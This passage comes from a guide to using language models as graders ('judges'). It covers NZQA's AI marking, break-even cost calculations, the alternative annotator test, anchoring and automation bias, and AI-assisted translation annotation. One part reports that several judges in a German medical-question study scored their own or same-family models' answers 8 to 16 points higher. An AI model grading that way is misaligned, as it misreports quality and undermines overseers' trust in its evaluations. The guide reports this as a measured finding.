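NZQA had estimated beforehand how much this checking would achieve. In a trial on about 35,000 responses, the model and the human markers agreed on about 80% of results. NZQA compared this with 87% agreement between people in end-of-year exams and 75% in school-based assessment, though both figures come from different kinds of work. For 50,000 scripts, it calculated that re-marking the 5,000 nearest the pass mark would raise agreement to 83%, and re-marking the nearest 20,000 would raise it to 93%. If a re-marked script counts as agreement because the human mark stands, re-marking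 20,000 at random would have reached only 88%, so checking the scripts nearest the pass mark corrects more results for the same money.

NZQA did not expect to save money, despite needing fewer markers. Its chief executive wrote in March 2025 that connecting the model to its existing technology would cancel out the saving on markers in the short to medium term. NZQA still expected no savings in the foreseeable future, according to talking points from that July.

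According to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, schools and students received results 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner in 2025 than in 2024 because of AI marking and other improvements to the process. Students who fail therefore have longer to prepare for the next sitting.

NZQA's automated scoring model takes considerable upkeep. NZQA retrains it after each round and commissioned an independent evaluation, *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026), which examined 32,406 answers from the first round of 2026 that people had marked without seeing the model's scores. Dong and Darr judged the model fit for continued use on this test, but using it on another would require a redesign, suitable training data and separate checks of accuracy and fairness. They also suggest that NZQA review how many scripts near the pass mark people need to mark, since agreement there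 was already high. Having people mark fewer of these scripts could reduce one of the main running costs.

A judge should suit a test with tens of thousands of scripts in each round, because the fixed costs are spread over so many scripts. NZQA still expected no early saving, which is a reason for caution for anyone with only 600 answers. A private company may have an easier time, though, since it doesn't have to fit a judge into a national exam system or convince the public that the marks are fair.

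### How many answers repay a judge

The company pays the judge's fixed cost, F, whether or not the judge turns out to be good enough. If it passes its test, which has probability p, the company saves an amount s on each of N answers. If it fails, people grade everything and the fixed cost is lost. The expected gain is p × s × N − F, which is zero when:

N = F / (p × s)

In the invented example, F is $11,500 and s is $30.75 − $5.10 = $25.65. The company breaks even at about 450 answers if the judge is certain to pass, and at about 900 if the judge has a 50% chance of passing.

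If the judge has a 50% chance of passing, the expected saving on a single run of 600 answers is therefore $7,695, which is $3,805 less than the fixed cost. To break even, the company would need to be about 75% confident that the judge will pass. If it expects five runs of 600, the expected saving at 50% odds rises to $38,475, leaving nearly $27,000 after the fixed cost.

These sums apply when the 100 labelled answers come from outside the 600. If they come from the same run, nobody has to grade them again, and the expected loss on a single run falls to about $2,000. The company can also label 30 answers first and abandon the judge if it is plainly bad.

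Five runs recover the cost of the judge only if it stays usable for all five. If only the judge's model changes, the company can repeat the test on the old labels for about $10. If the rubric changes, or the system starts to produce a different kind of answer, the company needs new labels. These cost $7,500, about half of the $15,390 that the judge saves on a run of 600.

The saving also depends on the share of answers that people check. If people check 40%, as in New Zealand, the saving per answer falls to $20.65 and the break-even point rises to about 560 answers, even with a judge that is sure to pass.

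Higher expert fees help less than one might expect, because the same experts write the labels.

| Expert's hourly rate | Fixed cost | Saving per answer | Break-even if sure to pass | Break-even at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $7,000 | $10.20 | 690 | 1,370 |
| $100 | $11,500 | $25.65 | 450 | 900 |
| $200 | $19,000 | $51.40 | 370 | 740 |
| $400 | $34,000 | $102.90 | 330 | 660 |

The break-even point never falls below about 290 answers, or 580 at even odds, however much the experts charge. At even odds, they would have to charge about $1,800 an hour for a single run of 600 answers to recover the cost of the judge. Higher fees increase the gain once there are enough answers. Over five runs at even odds, the expected gain is about $120,000 with experts at $400 an hour, more than four times the gain at $100.

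### Costs outside the break-even sum

The calculation counts the judge's grades as equal to an expert's, even for the 480 of 600 answers that nobody reads when 20% are checked. If the company has to correct the judge's pass rate for bias, the result will be less precise than 600 expert grades, and matching that precision may take more human grades than the 120 in the budget. The calculation also leaves out arrangements in which a judge shortens the expert's work, for instance by marking likely errors before she reads.

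It also doesn't count what experts learn by grading. The union paper argues that marking teaches teachers what the standards mean, and NZQA agrees that its markers gain insight into students' learning. A company whose experts stop reading answers may later struggle to find anyone who knows the rubric well enough to label a new test set.

The most serious omission is the harm from a wrong grade. Suppose the company sends every answer that passes to a client, and each wrong pass costs $500 to fix. If the judge wrongly passes three more answers in every hundred than the experts would, those mistakes cost an average of $15 per answer graded. The saving falls from $25.65 to $10.65 per answer, and the break-even point rises from 450 to about 1,080 answers. At just over five extra wrong passes in a hundred, the judge never pays for itself. If a wrong pass could lead to a $100,000 claim, one extra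 claim in every 3,900 answers would cancel the saving.

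## How to test a candidate judge against human graders

Testing a judge means comparing its grades with grades that people gave without seeing the judge's output. So even an evaluator who hopes to stop grading by hand first needs a round of human-only grading.

More than one person has to grade each answer so that the evaluator can compare the judge's disagreements with human graders to the graders' disagreements with each other. This is why the invented company's budget covers three experts grading the same 100 answers.

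### Why a fixed agreement threshold fails

A judge can pass a fixed agreement threshold, such as 80%, and still disagree with human raters far more often than they disagree with each other. The judge in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, passes or fails each piece of work on separate criteria. It agreed with human raters 96.2% of the time, but the raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time, so the judge disagreed with a rater about 19 times as often as another rater did. *MKA* also reports the judge's agreement as 96.4% of the human agreement rate, which makes the difference look trivial.

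OpenAI's judge for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, would also fail the 80% threshold, and so would the human experts. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, taking over an hour per comparison on average. OpenAI then trained a model to make the same comparisons. The model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

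The difference in accuracy is probably larger than those five points. If errors are independent, as the calculation for No More Marking's trial also assumed, each expert is right about 82% of the time and the judge about 75%. The judge's performance may also vary between occupations, but about five tasks per occupation are too few to test it on any one of them. OpenAI's researchers do not consider the judge "a full substitute" for expert graders, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

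The 66% agreement rate may not hold for newer models. Zheng and colleagues' judge agreed with people less often when the two systems it compared were close in quality, and *GDPval* (2026), the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR, describes the best models as approaching the experts. As that gap closes, the comparisons get harder for both human graders and the judge, so OpenAI would have to measure both agreement rates again.

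A judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other and still score too high or too low on average, because agreement ignores the direction of errors. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a judge's score was within 10 percentage points of a person's in 40% of cases, compared with 46.7% for two people's scores. The judge was still 6.4 points more lenient on average.

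### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror, 2025) proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a comparison between the judge and each human grader. The judge may stand in for a human grader if it matches the rest of the group about as well as a member of the group does.

1. At least three people separately grade the same items, usually 50 to 100 chosen at random. With only two graders, the test would merely show which of them the judge resembles more.
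2. The evaluator leaves one grader out and, for each item, checks whether the judge or the left-out grader is closer to the others. For pass/fail grades, closeness is the share of the others who gave the same grade. For numerical scores, it is the root-mean-square distance from the others' scores.
3. The evaluator calculates ρf, the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out grader, and ρh, the share on which the grader is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
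4. The evaluator subtracts an allowance, ε, from ρh because human grading costs more. The recommended values are 0.2 if the graders are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
5. A t-test checks whether ρf is convincingly above ρh − ε. Each item gets a value d, which is 1 if the grader is closer, −1 if the judge is closer and 0 for a tie. With n items, an average of d̄ and a standard deviation of s, the test statistic is t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n). The judge needs a clearly negative t.
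6. The evaluator repeats this for every grader and corrects for having run several tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of m with (i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). For three graders, the thresholds are about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The judge beats every grader up to the last p-value that meets its threshold.
7. The winning rate is the share of graders that the judge beats. The judge passes if this is at least 0.5, which means two graders out of three.

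The choice of ε can determine whether a judge passes. When Calderon, Reichart and Dror varied ε, nearly every judge failed on nearly every task at values below 0.05, and nearly every judge passed at values above 0.3. An evaluator should therefore set ε before seeing any results.

The recommended values also allow the judge to fall further short of better-qualified graders. That is reasonable when most answers would otherwise go ungraded, but hard to defend when wrongly passing an answer could harm a client. Calderon, Reichart and Dror allow other values if the evaluator can justify them, including by the consequences of mistakes.

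If only one expert is available, the evaluator can recruit less qualified graders and test whether their grades or the judge's are closer to the expert's. This test is easy to abuse, because a judge will look good if the graders it is compared with are bad enough.

### A test with 100 answers, and with 140

Suppose the invented company also wants to score each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5, and three experts score the same 100 answers. On one answer, the left-out expert gives a 3, the other two give a 4 and a 5, and the judge gives a 4. The judge's score is closer to the other two experts' scores than the left-out expert's is, so d is −1 for this answer.

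Across all 100 answers, the judge is at least as close as the expert on 80%, and the expert is at least as close as the judge on 85%. The expert is therefore strictly closer on 20 answers, the judge on 15, and they tie on 65. This gives a mean difference d̄ of 0.05 and a standard deviation s of about 0.59. The company sets ε at 0.15, stricter than the usual value for experts, because its clients rely on the scores. The t statistic is (0.05 − 0.15) / 0.059, or −1.69, and p is about 0.047.

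For simplicity, this example assumes the figures are the same whichever expert the company leaves out. All three p-values are therefore 0.047, above even the highest threshold of 0.027, so the judge beats none of the experts and fails the test. The table shows the results for the same percentages with a different number of answers or a different ε.

| Answers | ε | t | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
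| 100 | 0.15 | −1.69 | 0.047 | Fails |
| 140 | 0.15 | −2.00 | 0.024 | Passes |
| 100 | 0.20 | −2.53 | 0.006 | Passes |
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.84 | 0.20 | Fails |

Testing the judge on 140 answers instead of 100 doesn't make it better. A judge can fail just because the test had too few answers, and the company can check for this by looking at the uncertainty in d̄. With 100 answers, the judge trails the expert by 5 points, give or take about 12, so it could be anywhere from 7 points better to 17 points worse. The company should report that range along with the verdict.

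The company should set the number of answers in advance, because adding more until the judge passes gives a bad judge repeated opportunities to pass by chance. Adding 40 answers costs $3,000, but 140 would be too few. With an expected t so close to the threshold, a judge of exactly this quality would pass only about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the company would need roughly 270 answers, and having each graded three times would cost more than having experts grade all 600 once.

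Real data show the same effect. Calderon, Reichart and Dror tested GPT-4o on prompts that people had rated for quality. It beat 69% of the graders when all the ratings were used, but only 27% on average in repeated smaller tests with three graders and 100 prompts.

### Results on ten datasets

Calderon, Reichart and Dror tried their test on ten sets of human labels for material ranging from restaurant reviews to pictures of skin lesions. The six models they used as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now far behind the best, so the pass rates are mainly of historical interest. With basic instructions, at least one model passed on eight of the ten sets. The exceptions were SummEval, a set of summaries, and MT-Bench, the chatbot answers from Zheng and colleagues' study. Adding four graded examples to the prompt let two of the judges pass on SummEval.

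Within a single dataset, a model could pass on some questions and fail on others. On the skin lesions, all four models that could process images passed on the number of colours and the presence of a bluish glow, but none passed on asymmetry or irregular borders. In another dataset, experts assessed replies to queer teenagers seeking emotional support on ten questions. GPT-4o beat 75% of the experts on all ten questions combined, but reached a winning rate of 0.5 on only three when each was tested separately. Some of those failures may reflect the smaller samples, since each question had only 88 replies. Even so, passing on the combined data did not show that GPT-4o could assess whether a reply was complete.

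A judge can likewise pass overall and fail on one of the systems it grades. To check for this, an evaluator has to run the test separately for each system and apply the correction to all the p-values together. With five systems and three graders, there are 15 p-values, and the highest threshold falls from 0.027 to 0.015. Each system then needs more answers than a single overall test would.

A combined test can also miss errors at the pass mark. Suppose a score of 4 counts as a pass, and the judge gives a 4 to many answers that the experts give a 3. Each error is only one point, so the judge may still be about as close to the group as an individual expert is, but each one turns a fail into a pass.

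### Resemblance and truth

The test measures how closely a judge's grades match those of a particular group of graders. Calderon, Reichart and Dror prove that, for categories such as pass and fail, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority's grade. A judge that flags an error all three experts missed therefore scores worse than each of them on that item.

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) make resemblance to human graders their explicit goal. They replace each human grader in turn with a model, measure how much the group's agreement changes, and use an equivalence test to check whether any rise or fall is small. The test established equivalence on film ratings (p = 0.004) but did not establish it on PolitiFact, a set of fact-checked statements (p = 0.155). The method suits research on how people's opinions vary. It is less suitable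 for choosing a judge, because a judge that makes fewer random errors than a person could fail the test by raising the group's agreement too much.

A judge that resembles the graders is of little use if the graders are unreliable. With pass/fail grades, such a judge may well pass the test, although Calderon, Reichart and Dror expect noisy graders to make that unlikely. With three graders and pass/fail grades, the average difference between ρh and ρf is exactly the graders' agreement with each other minus the judge's agreement with them. If the graders and the judge all toss coins, both agreement rates are about 50% and the difference is about zero. With 100 answers and ε at 0.15, t is typically around −3, so the coin-tossing judge will usually pass. An evaluator should therefore check that the graders' kappa with each other is acceptable before testing any judge against them.

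A judge can also pass by always giving the most common grade. In the earlier kappa example, a judge that passed everything agreed with each of the two experts more often than they agreed with each other. That judge would easily pass the test if there were a third expert like them. Something similar happened on SummEval, where the majority of graders gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. Only Mistral-v3 passed on this criterion. It gave the top score to 97% of summaries, and its scores correlated at just 0.10 with the human ones.

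To correct for this, Calderon, Reichart and Dror suggest weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority grade is. If the experts pass 90 answers and fail 10, the 10 fails together count as much as the 90 passes. This makes the result less precise, since by their formula those 100 answers give only as much precision as 36 equally weighted ones. The company would need a larger sample, or one with more bad answers in it.

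### Choosing a prompt before the test

A test result applies to a model with a particular prompt, scale and settings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 judges by combining ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge saw the correct answers to 600 very difficult questions and decided whether another model's answers matched them. Accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%.

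The judges differed much more in the kinds of mistakes they made. Wrong passes made up 81% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest and most detailed one. Reasoning effort made almost no difference, but the choice of model mattered even more than the prompt. On answers where at least 90% but not all of the judges agreed, every error by GPT-5.5 was a wrong fail and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong pass. Two judges with the same accuracy could therefore report different pass rates.

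The accuracy figures are probably too high. For 553 of the 600 answers, the researchers treated the judges' own majority verdict as the truth, so a mistake that most of the judges shared counted as correct. But this doesn't explain why the prompts and models led to such different kinds of error.

In a second task, the judges rated how toxic or how positive sentences were, with human ratings as the reference. Changing only the rating scale moved a judge's average toxicity score by as much as 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. A scale from −3 to 3 caused most of the problems, probably because its zero looks like "neutral" rather than the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. No model was consistently best. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the twelve prompt and scale combinations for toxicity, but ninth in two others.

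These results give evaluators a good reason to try several designs, but picking the best one by its score on the test answers inflates that score. Suppose 20 prompts would each agree with the experts on 80% of answers in the long run. On a test of 100 answers, the highest score among them would be about 87% if their errors were independent. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same answers, but even with a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, the highest score would be about 84%.

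The company can avoid this by developing the prompt on other answers. Each of these answers needs only one expert grade, so 40 would cost $1,000. The company then chooses a single design and tests it once on the 100 answers that three experts have graded. If it changes the prompt after seeing the result, it needs new answers for the next test.

### Physicians and judges on German medical answers

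*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with physicians in a similar way, but without the formal test. Five models each filled in the one missing term in questions taken from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians then graded all five answers to the same 200 questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise.

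The researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, and each of nine judges with the majority of all ten physicians. The table shows the physicians' average result and the results for four of the judges.

| Grader | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A physician, on average | 0.709 | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.595 | 83.6% |
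| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash looks almost as good as a physician, but the comparison slightly favours the judges. When the physicians split evenly, there was no majority, so the researchers left the answer out of the judges' results. But they compared each physician with the majority of the others, and removing one physician from an even split always leaves a majority against that physician. The 21 evenly split answers among the 1,000 therefore counted as disagreements for the physicians but were excluded for the judges. Leaving them out for everyone would raise the physicians' agreement to roughly 90%, and their lead over Gemini 3 Flash from half a percentage point to more than two.

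That would still be a good result for the judge, but the grading was easy because the answers were single terms and the judges saw a reference answer. A judge has far more chances to miss something in an answer that takes an expert 15 minutes to grade.

Philipp and colleagues also tried majority votes from every combination of three, five or seven of the best seven judges. The best combination had a kappa only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even that gain is probably overstated, as they acknowledge, because they selected and evaluated the combination on the same questions.

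The researchers then looked for favouritism across all 3,800 questions in their benchmark. Four of the five judges that graded their own answers scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than judges from other model families did. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge overall, also scored answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model in the same family, higher than judges from other families did. Some of this may not be favouritism, because Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the most correct answers of the five models and weaker judges may have underrated it. The researchers had physicians' grades for nearly all of these answers, so comparing the judges with the physicians would have been more informative than comparing the judges with each other.

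The judges also rarely abstained. Seven of the nine abstained on about 0.5% of answers or less overall, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. An evaluator who wants people to check the doubtful answers therefore can't rely on these judges to identify them.

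## Letting graders see or use a judge's output

Even a judge that has passed its test can make an evaluation worse if graders see its output at the wrong time. An expert may start from the judge's grade and correct it, see that grade only after recording her own, or never see it. The choice affects how long grading takes and whether the judge's or the expert's mistakes end up in the result.

### Automation bias and anchoring

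An expert who defers too readily to the judge (automation bias) may leave a wrong mark in place or miss a mistake because the judge didn't mark it.

Anchoring is a more general effect, in which a number that people see first pulls their later estimates towards it, even when the number means nothing. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts the classic demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. Later research found the same effect in experts and in people with an incentive to be accurate.

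Unlike the wheel, a judge's grade usually carries some information, so relying on it can be reasonable. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters whose own ratings are noisy. But an expert who has seen the judge's grade can't tell how much it influenced her.

Having a second model review the grades doesn't avoid the problem. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving an earlier score, which was a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with the note, GPT-4.1 by 0.41 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 0.71. Some of the drop may come from the word "revision" rather than the earlier score. Still, an evaluator who uses one judge to check another should hide the first judge's grades.

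### Why correcting differs from grading afresh

An expert who grades from scratch searches the whole answer for errors and then decides how serious they are. When she corrects a judge's list of errors, she mostly checks the ones listed, which is quick because they are already located. She should also search the rest of the answer for errors the judge missed, but nothing on the page prompts her to.

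Suppose that 360 of the 600 invented answers deserve a pass. An expert working alone misgrades 8% of the good answers and 8% of the bad ones, so she makes 48 mistakes and reports a pass rate of 58%. The judge passes all 360 good answers but also 60 of the 240 bad ones. If the expert sees the judge's grades first, keeps all the correct grades and catches half of the wrong passes, only 30 mistakes remain. But all 30 are wrong passes, so she reports a pass rate of 65%, which is further from the true 60% than the 58% she reported alone.

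Two experts would also agree more often. Working alone, they would agree on about 85% of the answers if their errors were independent. If both saw the judge's grades and each caught half of the wrong passes, they would agree on 95%. The company would see fewer mistakes and fewer disputes, but it would see no sign that its pass rate had become less accurate.

### Pre-marked errors in translations

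The most detailed test of this arrangement is *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), which starts from a method called Error Span Annotation. A translator marks each error as minor or major, then scores the segment from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues designed the method as a cheaper alternative to a protocol that also requires the type of each error.

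In the assisted version, GPT-4 marked the errors first. Translators could delete, change or add marks, and then set the score themselves. The researchers instructed the model to mark too much rather than too little, because a person can delete a false mark faster than she can find an error the model missed. They hired 21 professional translators, all native speakers of German, and used 13 sets of English-to-German translations, one of them by people. Each set had 207 segments, averaging 18 words.

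| | Unaided | With pre-marked errors | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 58 s | 52 s | – |
| Time per marked error | 71 s | 31 s | – |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 | 1.51 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 | – |
| Correlation between two translators' scores | 0.376 | 0.533 | – |
| Planted errors marked | 56% | 71% | – |
| Damaged version scored lower than the original | 86% | 76% | – |

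Zouhar and colleagues emphasise that pre-marking halved the time per error, but this mostly reflects the larger number of marks, of which an average of 1.51 were there before the translator started. A translator who accepted everything unread after five seconds would take about three seconds per error. The reported unaided time of 71 seconds per error also doesn't match 58 seconds divided by 0.45 errors, which is 129 seconds, so the researchers must have averaged it in some other way.

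Time per segment is the better measure of cost, and it fell by only about 10%. Different translators seem to have worked with and without the marks, so even this six-second drop may partly reflect who was in each group. If the 10% carried over to the invented company, it would save $2.50 an answer, or $1,500 in all, which is less than half of the $4,000 set-up cost.

The extra marks may be real errors that unaided translators missed, or trivial ones that they would have ignored. The count alone doesn't show which, because Kocmi and colleagues' two groups of annotators had differed even more in how many errors they marked without any help from a model. Pre-marking also lowered the average score by 5 points, so an evaluator who adopts it can't compare the new scores with earlier ones.

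### Higher agreement without proof of accuracy

The translators' scores agreed more when they started from the same error marks from a model, which would be expected even if those marks were wrong. Zouhar and colleagues accept this explanation for scores calculated from the marks, where the correlation rose from 0.327 to 0.671. They consider the rise from 0.376 to 0.533 more meaningful because people alone set those scores. But each translator set the score straight after reading the model's marks, which the researchers describe as priming, so seeing the same marks probably made these scores more similar too.

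They also found that 2,000 assisted annotations ranked the systems as consistently as 2,500 unaided ones. With the shorter time per segment, this would cut annotation hours by about 28%. But they measured consistency by comparing the ranking from part of the data with the ranking from all of it. A grader with a steady bias would do well on this test, and GPT-4 did well on it when grading without humans.

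The best evidence that accuracy improved is that the assisted scores correlated better than the unaided scores with error annotations that other experts had made separately. However, the model was prompted to mark errors in the style of those annotations, which may explain part of the improvement.

Zouhar and colleagues present several pieces of evidence against automation bias. Translators edited as many marks at the end of the work as at the beginning, so they did not become more trusting with practice. They could still have trusted the marks too much from the start, so the researchers also planted errors. In 12 of every 100 segments, they replaced part of a translation with nonsense, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never", and left it unmarked. Assisted translators marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unaided ones. They also became more suspicious afterwards,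 accepting 73% of the model's marks in the next document, down from 84% in the one before.

These results are good evidence against blind acceptance. But translators gave the damaged version a lower score than the original in only 76% of cases with help, compared with 86% without. This result is more important because the scores determine how the systems rank. One possible reason for the drop is that the originals already had more marked errors and lower scores, which left less room for another error to matter. The reported overall pass rate on these checks, 69% with help and 65% without, hides the drop. Nonsense about squirrels is also easier to notice than a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, which is the kind of error a model is more likely to miss.

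The assisted translators ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 first, as GPT-4 did when it judged alone, which the researchers take as a sign of bias towards that system. They suggest using two different models to mark errors. They also warn against using assisted annotations to test automatic metrics, because the annotations will be biased towards the metric that supplied the marks. For the same reason, assisted grades can't serve as reference labels for a judge.

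A second look can also help without a model. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had translation experts review marks that they, another person or a model had made. Quality improved, mostly because the reviewers found errors the first pass missed. Some of the benefit of pre-marking may therefore come from having two passes rather than from the model. Two human passes avoid the model's bias but take more human time.

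### What later translation campaigns adopted

Pre-marking is available in standard software but does not seem to be standard practice. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, offer it as an option in their annotation tool and report that WMT, the annual translation evaluation, is using the tool this year. WMT's annotators marked errors themselves in 2025, and for 2026 WMT planned a "contrastive" method, in which an annotator sees several translations of the same text together (WMT, 2026).

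WMT has a particular reason to avoid pre-marking. According to the organisers' instructions for WMT (2026), the human annotations also serve as the correct answers in its competition between automatic error-finders. Pre-marking would favour any entry that resembled the model that made the marks.

The contrastive method may also save more time. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations, with one to four versions on screen. With three versions, the time per segment fell 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two translators' scores narrowed from 20 points to 17. Part of the saving may come from less thorough work, since the translators marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. A translation scored only about half a point lower out of 100 when a stronger one was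 shown beside it.

The two studies used different languages, systems and translators, so 31% and 10% aren't directly comparable. But an evaluator with several systems should probably try showing their answers together before paying for a model's help. A company with only one system to grade doesn't have this option.

### The experiment with 410 annotators

People can defer to a model much more when they are less expert and the task has less definite answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The workers labelled quotations from community conversations, not AI outputs, but the question of how suggestions affect a person's labels is the same.

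The main task used 200 quotations from New Yorkers talking about Covid and vaccination. Five workers read each quotation and chose from 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". One group saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a list, as a list labeled as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers already in the form.

The researchers had expected suggestions to save time, but workers took 54 seconds per quotation without them, 78 or 79 with a list, and 66 with highlighted answers. The assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down.

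Assisted workers reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but their failure rate on simple comprehension questions didn't differ significantly from that of unaided workers. Confidence is therefore poor evidence that assistance has improved the work.

Seeing GPT-4's suggestions changed which labels workers chose. At least three of the five workers chose a proposed label 40% of the time without suggestions and 81% to 87% of the time with them, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. All five workers chose a proposed label 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when it was already highlighted. A majority vote doesn't remove this influence, because all five workers have seen the same suggestion.

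Showing workers GPT-4's list could change what a researcher concludes. Unaided workers applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 quotations, making it one of the rarest reasons for getting vaccinated. Workers who saw the list applied the label to 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the two sets of human labels to test GPT-4. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the whole improvement came from its influence on the human labelers. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose about as much when its own suggestions influenced the labels.

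None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. With 20 labels to choose from, unaided workers may have missed some that applied and that a suggestion would have reminded them of, and there was no independent answer to check against. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence. Experts might resist more, as the professional translators partly did. But even if the assisted labels were better, they would be no use for testing GPT-4.

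### Grading first and comparing afterwards

An evaluator can keep the first human grade independent and still use a judge to find mistakes. The table compares several arrangements on the invented answers, 60% of which deserve a pass. The figures are based on the expert and judge described above, with errors assumed to be independent, and exclude the $11,500 cost of building and testing the judge. When the expert sees the judge's grade first, grading is assumed to take 10% less time, as in the translation study.

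| Arrangement | Grading cost | Wrong verdicts | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, no judge | $15,000 | 48 | 58% |
| One expert who sees the judge's grade first | $13,600 | 30 | 65% |
| One expert and the judge separately, another expert settles disagreements | $17,500 | 13 | 61% |
| Two experts separately, a third settles disagreements | $32,250 | 11 | 60% |

In the simplest safe arrangement, the expert records her grade, then sees the judge's grade and reasons and decides whether to change her own. The evaluator keeps her first and final grades but uses only the first to test the judge. The first reading takes as long as it would without a judge. In the invented example, she and the judge would disagree on about 98 answers, and reconsidering each for five minutes would add about $820.

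Reconsidering can still make the expert's results worse, because she was right and the judge was wrong in 55 of those 98 cases. The graders in Zheng and colleagues' study were willing to change their choice in 34% of disagreements. If she switched to the judge's choice that often regardless of who was right, she would correct about 15 of her own mistakes and add about 19 new ones. She would do better if the judge's reasons helped her tell whether she or the judge was right, for instance by quoting the sentence that contains the error.

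If the expert and the judge grade in parallel and a second expert settles disagreements, the first expert isn't put under this pressure. The second expert shouldn't know which grade came from the judge. In the example, this leaves almost as few wrong verdicts as using two experts on every answer and costs $3,250 less, at about $29,000 with the $11,500 added.

The result depends on the judge and the expert making different mistakes. If the judge also passed every bad answer that the expert wrongly passed, those 19 answers would never reach the other expert, and wrong verdicts would rise from 13 to about 25. Parallel grading therefore removes automation bias from the first grade but not the errors that people and models share.

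Jisc, which provides digital services to British education, ran year-long pilots of three AI marking tools with 38 colleges and universities. According to FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*, participants found that keeping a human in the loop "can be hard to maintain in practice", and that parallel marking helped. The initial findings show that teachers recognised the problem and found parallel marking workable, but they include no figures for accuracy or time to show how well it works. Jisc considered feedback during a course the safest and most effective use of the tools, since a mistake there does not decide anyone's final mark.

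### Criteria written by people and applied by a judge

People can also decide what a good answer must contain and have the judge look for it. Dietz (2026) argues for this division of work in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and rejects two common alternatives. In the first, people check a model's proposals and tend to approve them, which she calls the rubber-stamp effect. In the second, people give long answers a single overall score without help, and they tire, change their standards and miss details.

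Her tool stores each criterion as a "nugget", a single piece of information that an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The work has several steps:

1. The expert reads some answers in random order, without the systems' names, and highlights important passages or writes notes.
2. A model turns each note into a clear question, which the expert can edit. For a report on avocado farming, a note about crime becomes a question about how rising demand has contributed to it.
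3. The model shows which answers it thinks address the question, with quotations, so that the expert can reword a question that matches too much or too little.
4. The judge checks every answer against every nugget, and the expert inspects the resulting ranking and can change the weights.

The model can't add its own criteria, so every criterion comes from something a person highlighted or wrote. An expert who thinks a grade is wrong can also see which nugget caused it.

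The saving depends on how many answers share a question. If the 600 answers in the hypothetical example all respond to different questions and each checklist takes 15 minutes to write, the checklists cost as much as grading the answers. If six systems answer the same 100 questions, writing 100 checklists at 30 minutes each costs $5,000, plus whatever the company spends checking the judge's work, instead of $15,000.

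Dietz presents a prototype and argues for its design but reports no experiment. EuroExec gives some idea of the bias that can remain even when a judge applies checklists written by experts. Its judge scored the weakest model about 11 points lower than people did but almost agreed with them about the strongest.

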